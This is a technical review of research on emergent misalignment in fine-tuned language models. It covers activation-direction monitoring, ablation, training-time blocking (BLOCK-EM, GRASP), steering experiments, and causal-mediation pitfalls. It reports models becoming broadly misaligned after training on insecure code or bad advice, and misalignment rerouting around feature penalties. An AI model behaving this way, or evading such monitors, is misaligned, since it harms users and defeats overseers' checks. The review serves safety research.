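Fine-tuning shifts a model's activations, and the shift along certain directions predicts how the model will behave. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied this in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights each, in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. Before fine-tuning, they found a direction for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They wrote system prompts that called for the trait and others that called for its opposite, and took the difference in the model's average activations between the two sets as the direction. During fine-tuning, they measured every ten steps how far the average activations on 115 neutral prompts had moved along each direction.

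They used four datasets to learn to predict the misalignment rate from the seven shifts, then tested the predictions on 468 checkpoints from three others. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6 percent of its scored responses were misaligned. A randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint had a higher predicted rate than a randomly chosen safe one 98.9 percent of the time. When the prediction used just one direction, for "evil", the figure was 93.9 percent.

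The total distance the activations had moved, regardless of direction, did about as well as the evil direction, at 95.9 percent. Much of the correlation may therefore reflect how much training changed the model rather than in which direction. The 468 checkpoints also came from only 36 training runs, so they are not independent observations.

Harmless training also moves activations. Nghiem and colleagues trained some copies of each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and others on safe answers to the same questions. The safe answers caused 72 percent as much activation drift as the dangerous ones in Llama and 65 percent as much in Qwen. But no model trained on safe answers gave more than 0.46 percent misaligned responses, while those trained on dangerous answers gave 7.4 to 26.4 percent. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares 24 versions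 of Qwen3-8B, each fine-tuned to have a different trait. Their activation shifts had a common direction that accounted for about half the size of each shift.

### Carriers and markers

Suppose training on bad advice moves a model's activations five units along some direction and makes 20 percent of its responses misaligned. The shift may cause the misalignment, with each unit adding 4 percentage points. Or training may have changed something else that both causes the misalignment and moves the activations, so that the shift tracks the cause without influencing the outcome. If it tracks the cause closely, models with equal shifts will have equal misalignment rates in both cases, whatever their training data. Adjusting for the shift will therefore make the estimated effect of the data disappear whether or not the shift causes the misalignment.

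An effect that partly survives adjustment is no easier to interpret. The shift on neutral prompts imperfectly measures the shift on the questions that reveal misalignment, so part of the effect can survive adjustment even if the whole effect works through the shift. Time order doesn't help much either. In the 24 test runs where the model became dangerous, Nghiem and colleagues' prediction crossed the danger threshold before the behavior did in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four.

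*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a shift that may be only a marker. The study compares two ways of writing training text that teaches a model false facts, and measures the original model's activations as it reads each kind. One kind scored higher on a sycophancy direction for all seven facts. But the prompt used to generate that text told the writer to assert the claim and never qualify it, which is already a compliant stance. The researchers warn that the higher score may reflect this framing rather than the misalignment that the text later causes.

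Removing the shift would distinguish between the two explanations in the example. The misalignment would disappear if the shift were a carrier and stay at 20 percent if it were a marker. Researchers can also intervene at other points to answer different questions.

| Question | Design | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Does a property of the training text matter? | Train copies of one model on texts that differ in that property | The trained copies |
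| Does the trained model depend on a direction? | Remove the direction while the trained model runs | The trained model with and without it |
| Does learning the behavior depend on the direction? | Block the direction during training | Models trained with and without the block |
| Can the direction produce the behavior? | Add it to a model that has had no bad training | That model with and without it |
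| How much of the effect passes through the direction? | Give each checkpoint the value the direction has in the other checkpoint on the same text | Both checkpoints, with their own and exchanged values |

### Changing one property of the training text

In Han's experiment on ambiguous questions, when the correct reply was that the answer is unknown, models trained on restyled text gave an answer more often than models trained on the unedited text. The restyled text was much shorter but also differed in other ways. Han therefore made a third version by cutting each unedited response at a sentence boundary to roughly match the length of its restyled counterpart. A fourth version was short but kept hedges and clarifying questions. Han trained three copies of the model on each version.

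| Training text | Typical length of the text, in characters | Median length of the trained models' responses | Change in answer rate in each run, in points | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1,076 | 1,294 | −1.39, −1.60, −1.60 | −1.53 |
| Unedited, cut short | About 143 | 1,306 | −0.58, −0.01, −0.87 | −0.49 |
| Restyled | 143 | 115 | +1.34, +0.46, +0.65 | +0.82 |
| Short, with hedges kept | 153 | 195 | −0.64, +1.71, −2.52 | −0.48 |

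Before seeing any results, Han set a rule for interpreting the third version, the shortened text. Changes within the range seen with the restyled text would mean that length was responsible, and changes within the range seen with the unedited text would mean that something else about the restyling was responsible. The changes fell between the two ranges, so the rule left the question open.

Cutting the responses short also changed their content, because a response tends to commit to an answer early and qualify it later. The share of examples with a hedge fell from 51.5 to 23.5 percent, and the share with a clarifying question fell from 33.7 to 8.7 percent. The models trained on the cut text therefore learned from examples that were shorter and also committed more firmly to an answer.

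The models trained on shortened text answered about one point more often than those trained on the full text, but they still wrote long responses, so the experiment rules out writing less as the cause of that difference. Han also limited replies to the ambiguous questions to 16 tokens, so response length had little room to matter there.

The version that kept the hedges was meant to settle the question, but the results of its three runs varied too much to do so. One was closest to the average for the shortened text, one to that for the restyled text, and one to that for the unedited text, so a single run could have led Han to any of three conclusions. This version also ended more of its examples with a question (15.2 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for the restyled version), because a short response that keeps its clarifying question usually has to end with it.

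The result is the total effect of the edit, including the effects of anything it changed besides the intended property, as in Rao and colleagues' experiment with shortened safe answers.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, draw a causal graph for a case in which the intended property is the author's purpose. The people who create a dataset choose both the task, such as writing insecure code, and the kind of author who appears to be doing it, such as someone hiding a vulnerability on purpose. Every example then has both, so a model fine-tuned on the data learns them together. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues call the creators' intent a confounder because it causes both the task and the apparent author. It does not confound the effect of the dataset as a whole, because the researcher assigns the dataset.

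The study that first reported emergent misalignment separated task from author by keeping the insecure code but changing its stated purpose to teaching a security class. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Nadaf repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and did not find the same ordering. Models trained on the original data gave 1.8 to 5.2 percent misaligned responses, while those trained on the educational version gave 4.5 to 8.0 percent. Nadaf did find a small difference in the expected direction at the first training step, where the original data pushed the model toward misaligned answers about 7 percent more strongly. This is evidence that the stated purpose affects the start of learning, but at this scale the effect did not appear in the trained models' responses.

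Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, changed the purpose in a similar way, by adding a note to the training prompts that presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, misaligned responses fell from 4.75 percent to zero, but the share of the model's code that was insecure also fell, from 27.8 to 9.7 percent. The note may have stopped the insecure code from implying a bad author, but it may also have made the model learn less from it.

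### Removing a direction while the model runs

If h is the model's current activations and d is a direction scaled to have a length of 1, the standard way to remove the direction is to replace h with

h − (h · d)d

The product h · d is the activations' coordinate along d, so this sets that coordinate to zero and leaves the activations unchanged in every perpendicular direction.

Drake and Eberstadt removed a misalignment direction from a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct trained on bad medical advice. They computed the direction as the difference between the model's average activations on misaligned and aligned responses. Removing it in a group of late layers reduced misaligned responses from 21.4 to 9.8 percent, with no loss of coherence. Removing it in every layer reduced them to 3.1 percent but also made the responses less coherent. Removing a random direction left the rate near 22 percent,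 and so did removing a misalignment direction taken from a model trained on insecure code.

This is good evidence that the direction influences the output and is not just a marker, because removing it changed the output more than removing a random direction did. Drake and Eberstadt call the result evidence of causal necessity, but nearly half of the misalignment remained after the intervention that kept the model coherent. They also ran it on only one trained model.

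Let X be 1 for the fine-tuned checkpoint and 0 for the original, and let M be the coordinate along the direction. The experiment compares Y(1, M(1)) with Y(1, 0). The total indirect effect is the difference between Y(1, M(1)) and Y(1, M(0)), where M(0) is the coordinate in the original model on the same text. The two comparisons agree only if the original model's coordinate is zero, which there is no reason to expect. A direction for misalignment may overlap with directions that the original model uses for ordinary work. In Nadaf's experiments, for example, the cosine between the persona directions and one that represents the model's role as an assistant averaged 0.565, where 0 means no overlap and 1 a perfect match. Setting such a coordinate to zero may therefore remove more than fine-tuning added.

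Removing a direction can also make it look less important than it is, because other directions may carry the same information or later layers may compensate, as backup heads do. When Nadaf removed a set of persona directions from an already fine-tuned model, its misalignment fell by 36 percent (95 percent interval, 17 to 52 percent). Nadaf notes that the remaining misalignment could pass through other routes or could have survived because the intervention was too weak.

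### Blocking a direction during training

Nadaf got a much larger effect from the same directions by removing them from the model's activations at every step of fine-tuning on bad advice. To find the directions, Nadaf had the original model process identical responses under two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a careful one. Since the words were the same, the difference in activations reflected only who was supposed to be speaking.

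The block reduced the share of misaligned responses from 27.7 percent to zero across all 83 groups of test prompts. Blocking an equal number of random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent. Misalignment also stayed at zero when Nadaf first removed the part of the directions that overlapped with the assistant direction, so the result does not depend on that overlap.

But the blocked model also failed to learn the narrow behavior in the training data. Its score for following the bad advice it was trained on fell from 0.902 to 0.000. A model that has learned nothing from bad advice will not generalize from it, so the block may have prevented misalignment by preventing learning. The score adds to the ambiguity because Nadaf derived it from the same alignment scores as the outcome, so any intervention that makes all responses more aligned would lower it. Nadaf concludes that the experiment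 cannot separate removing a tendency toward misalignment from removing the ability to represent a bad character at all.

Drake and Eberstadt report that an earlier method, concept ablation fine-tuning, reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-weight coding model. The method removes chosen directions during training and restores them for testing. In their own version, they blocked a single persona direction, and 2.0 percent of coherent prose responses were misaligned, compared with 5.1 percent when they blocked a random direction. Both models wrote insecure code at similar rates, so blocking the persona direction did not reduce misalignment only by preventing the model from learning to write such code. Each condition had one training run.

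Comparing a model trained with a block to an ordinary fine-tuned model gives the total effect of changing the training procedure, not the indirect effect defined earlier. A block at one training step changes the weights, and those weights affect every later step, so the two final models differ in much more than the value of one coordinate. The total effect can be larger than the indirect effect if the block disrupts other learning, or smaller if the model learns another way to produce the same behavior.

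In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) observed such a route appear. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set, to find features whose activity differed between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a version fine-tuned on bad financial advice. From these, they kept 20 features that made the original model misaligned when added and realigned the fine-tuned model when subtracted. In new training runs, they added a penalty whenever one of these features moved further in the harmful direction than in the original model.

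After ordinary training, 40 percent of responses were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21 percent, and a penalty 100 times as strong reduced it to 2.8 percent, but 12 percent of responses were then incoherent. Training only the layers up to the penalized one worked better, reducing misaligned responses from 38 to 3 percent with little incoherence. Penalizing random features did not have the same effect, nor did penalizing features chosen for how much they had changed in training, without testing what they did. This supports the distinction between markers and carriers, since a large change was not enough to identify a feature that affected misalignment.

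*BLOCK-EM* reports that its method reduced misalignment by an average of 93 percent across six kinds of bad training data at one penalty strength. At that strength, incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points and performance on the trained task fell by about 4 percent. The paper's abstract gives a reduction of up to 95 percent, while the abstract on the conference website gives 97 percent. The 97 percent figure appears to come from a variant with a differently chosen set of features, which reached 97.71 percent. For the main method, 93 percent is the best figure to quote, because "up to" describes the most favorable of many settings.

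All of these results came from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. They considered three explanations. The features might have changed meaning, later layers might have learned to bypass the penalty, or earlier layers might have learned to use other features at the penalized layer that the penalty did not cover.

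To test whether misalignment was bypassing the penalty through changes in later layers, they froze those layers, but misalignment still returned. They then ran the original model alongside the misaligned one and, as each new token was generated, replaced the misaligned model's activations at the penalized layer with the original's. This eliminated the misalignment, so the harmful signal was already present at that layer. They repeated their search and found new features there that could steer the model toward misalignment. Penalizing both the old and new features kept the rate of misalignment lower. This is strong evidence that the misalignment was rerouted through other features, though they did less to test whether the old features had changed their meaning.

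Longer training would shrink the 93 percent reduction even with the same features and penalty, so that figure is not the share of the effect that passes through the 20 features. Nadaf, by contrast, found that misalignment did not return after a second pass through the data. Removing a direction completely may leave fewer ways to reroute the effect than a penalty does, although the studies also used different models and chose directions differently.

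Drake and Eberstadt found that pushing a model away from a direction during training can increase the behavior the push was meant to reduce. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice while subtracting the persona direction from its activations. The average misalignment rate over three training runs rose from 24.2 to 49.7 percent. They attribute the increase to training compensating for the push. Suppose the model fits the data best when its coordinate along the direction is 3. If the researchers subtract 4 during training, the weights have to produce 7, and when the subtraction stops, the coordinate is 7. Removing the direction completely doesn't create this incentive, because anything the weights produce along it is erased.

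This result is further evidence that the direction matters, since pushing along random directions did not raise misalignment above the rate in ordinary training. But a researcher who interpreted it as they would a removal experiment would conclude that the direction protects against misalignment.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object to removing a direction from the activations, because the original model may have legitimate uses for it. Their method, GRASP, only stops training from increasing the model's reliance on that direction. They first fine-tune a model normally and find the largest component of the change in each weight matrix. Then they restart from the original model and remove that component from every update. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, this eliminated the misalignment caused by training on insecure code and kept 98 percent of the performance on the trained task. In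 a much smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold.

Nadaf also tried blocking updates to the weights, but this had no effect. With the block, 26.6 percent of responses were misaligned, compared with 26.7 percent without it. The result may differ from Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' because they took their directions from the weight changes, while Nadaf took directions from activations. Further tests showed that fine-tuning changes the weights mostly along directions other than Nadaf's. A failed block on the weights is weak evidence that a direction is unimportant, because the block may have been in the wrong place.

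GRASP also has a weakness, because it assumes that the largest component of the change is the unwanted trait. If a fine-tune's largest component were the general drift that many fine-tunes share, GRASP would block that drift instead.

### Adding a direction to an untouched model

If adding a direction to a model that has had no bad training makes the model misaligned, the direction can cause misalignment. This doesn't show that fine-tuning works through that direction. A system prompt that tells a model to be cruel would also cause harmful responses, even though fine-tuning doesn't work by adding a sentence to the prompt.

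Some directions that can change a model's behavior form long before any fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) takes persona directions from checkpoints saved during pretraining, the initial training on general text, and adds each to the same finished model. A sycophancy direction from a checkpoint that had processed 12.6 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of the total, raised the finished model's sycophancy score by 4.71 points.

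When Nadaf steered the original model along the persona directions, the misalignment rate rose with each increase in strength, from 0.0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 percent. A random vector of the same size caused no misalignment at any strength. At the highest of these strengths, the steered original model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one.

In the earlier notation, this experiment compares Y(0, m) with Y(0, M(0)) for a value m the researcher chooses. The difference is the natural indirect effect only if m equals M(1), the value fine-tuning produces. A misalignment rate above the fine-tuned model's suggests that the strongest setting changed the mediator more than fine-tuning does, or that other changes during fine-tuning partly suppress misalignment.

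Drake and Eberstadt's transplant also changes the model. They took a direction from one fine-tuned checkpoint and added it to another model that shared only its pretraining. Directions from three training runs made an average of 2.83 percent of responses misaligned, compared with about 1.1 percent for random directions. In a larger test, a direction from one run made 3.55 percent of responses misaligned, compared with 0.38 percent for a direction that represented sentiment. The direction can therefore cause misalignment without the other changes made by the same fine-tuning run.

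The effect was small, though, and it depended on which model received the direction. Drake and Eberstadt write that they needed a second model because the base model, which has had no training as an assistant, mostly became incoherent when they added the direction. But in a separate test with recalibrated strengths, which they describe as inconclusive, the base model did become misaligned and two instruction-tuned models resisted. These results are hard to reconcile. The effect of a direction evidently depends on the rest of the model and on the strength chosen, so a result from one model may not apply to another.

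Adding a direction to a model may produce a behavior even if training cannot instill the behavior through that direction. Drake and Eberstadt also pushed a model toward the persona direction while training it on insecure code, and this caused no more misalignment than pushing it along a random direction. The result is only suggestive because they used the 7-billion-parameter model, in which insecure code has little effect anyway.

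### Why necessity and sufficiency do not give a share

Researchers often present removal as a test of necessity and addition as a test of sufficiency. Even if both succeed, the direction may not carry the whole effect, or even most of it. Nadaf found that blocking the persona directions during training prevented 100 percent of the misalignment, while removing them afterwards eliminated 36 percent. Adding them to the original model produced 164 percent as much misalignment as fine-tuning did. These three figures cannot all be the share of the effect that passes through the directions.

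Invented rates for a similar case show where such numbers can come from:

| | Direction at its original value | Direction at its fine-tuned value | Direction pushed further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 5% | 45% |
| Fine-tuned model | 18% | 28% | not tested |

Fine-tuning raises misalignment from 0 to 28 percent. Restoring the direction's original value in the fine-tuned model lowers the rate by 10 points, so the total indirect effect is 36 percent of the total effect. Giving the original model the fine-tuned value raises the rate by 5 points, so the natural indirect effect is 18 percent of the total effect. Most of the effect does not pass through the direction, even though both interventions change the misalignment rate and a strong enough addition produces more misalignment than fine-tuning does. The mediated interaction is positive because the direction does more harm in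 a model that fine-tuning has also changed in other ways.

To measure the share, a researcher would have to fill in the first two columns by patching activations between checkpoints. At each token, both checkpoints would process the text written so far, and the researcher would replace one checkpoint's coordinate along the direction with the other's. Ustaomeroglu and Qu did something similar when they replaced activations in the misaligned model with the original model's. But they replaced all the activations at one layer, which shows where the harmful signal was, not how much of it a particular direction carried.

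If swapping the coordinate between the two checkpoints removed the whole effect in one and reproduced it in the other, the direction would account for the whole effect by either definition. Otherwise, a paper should report both the share removed and the share reproduced, since the two can differ.

### Controls, doses and training runs

Adding or removing any direction disturbs a network, and the disturbance can itself change behavior, so an experiment needs a control that disturbs the network to the same degree. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed a model along random directions during training on bad medical advice, misalignment fell from 21.8–26.8 percent to 15.5–19.4 percent. In another of Nadaf's experiments, which kept training from changing certain weight directions linked to misalignment, the model's preference for misaligned answers fell by 0.541. Restricting random directions also lowered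 it, by 0.149, so part of the drop was a general effect of restricting the weights.

Random directions are a weak control, however, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a few directions chosen at random from thousands will contain very little of what the network uses. Nadaf's control blocked as many directions as the main experiment but removed less of the activations. It also used only one random draw, so the confidence interval reflects variation between prompts but not between random choices of direction. A better control would be a meaningful direction of similar importance, such as Drake and Eberstadt's sentiment direction or one taken from a harmless fine-tune. A harmless fine-tune is especially useful for checking that a direction is specific to misalignment, because so many fine-tunes share a general drift.

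Testing a series of strengths is more informative than testing only one. In Nadaf's series, the rate rose by 0.3 points at first and by more than 25 points at the last step, so a researcher who tested only a weak setting would have concluded that the directions were harmless. The series also shows the strength at which the model starts to break down. If the researcher measures how far fine-tuning moves the activations, they can also read off the effect at that strength, which is needed to estimate the natural indirect effect.

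Collecting more responses from one trained model does not show how much results vary between training runs. In one of Drake and Eberstadt's comparisons, training on insecure code seemed to move a model further from the persona direction than training on secure code did, by 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. Over four runs, the average difference was 0.008, with a standard deviation of 0.032. For the transplant, they left out a fourth run because it produced only one misaligned response in 251, too few to calculate a direction. The average of 2.83 percent therefore covers only runs in which misalignment appeared.

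Three runs per condition is still very few. In Han's experiment, all three models trained on restyled text answered more often than all three trained on unedited text. Even this complete separation gives an exact p-value of 0.10, because two of the 20 ways to divide six models into two groups of three are this extreme. Han therefore relies on the size and consistency of the gap. Four runs per condition would have allowed a p-value as low as 0.03.
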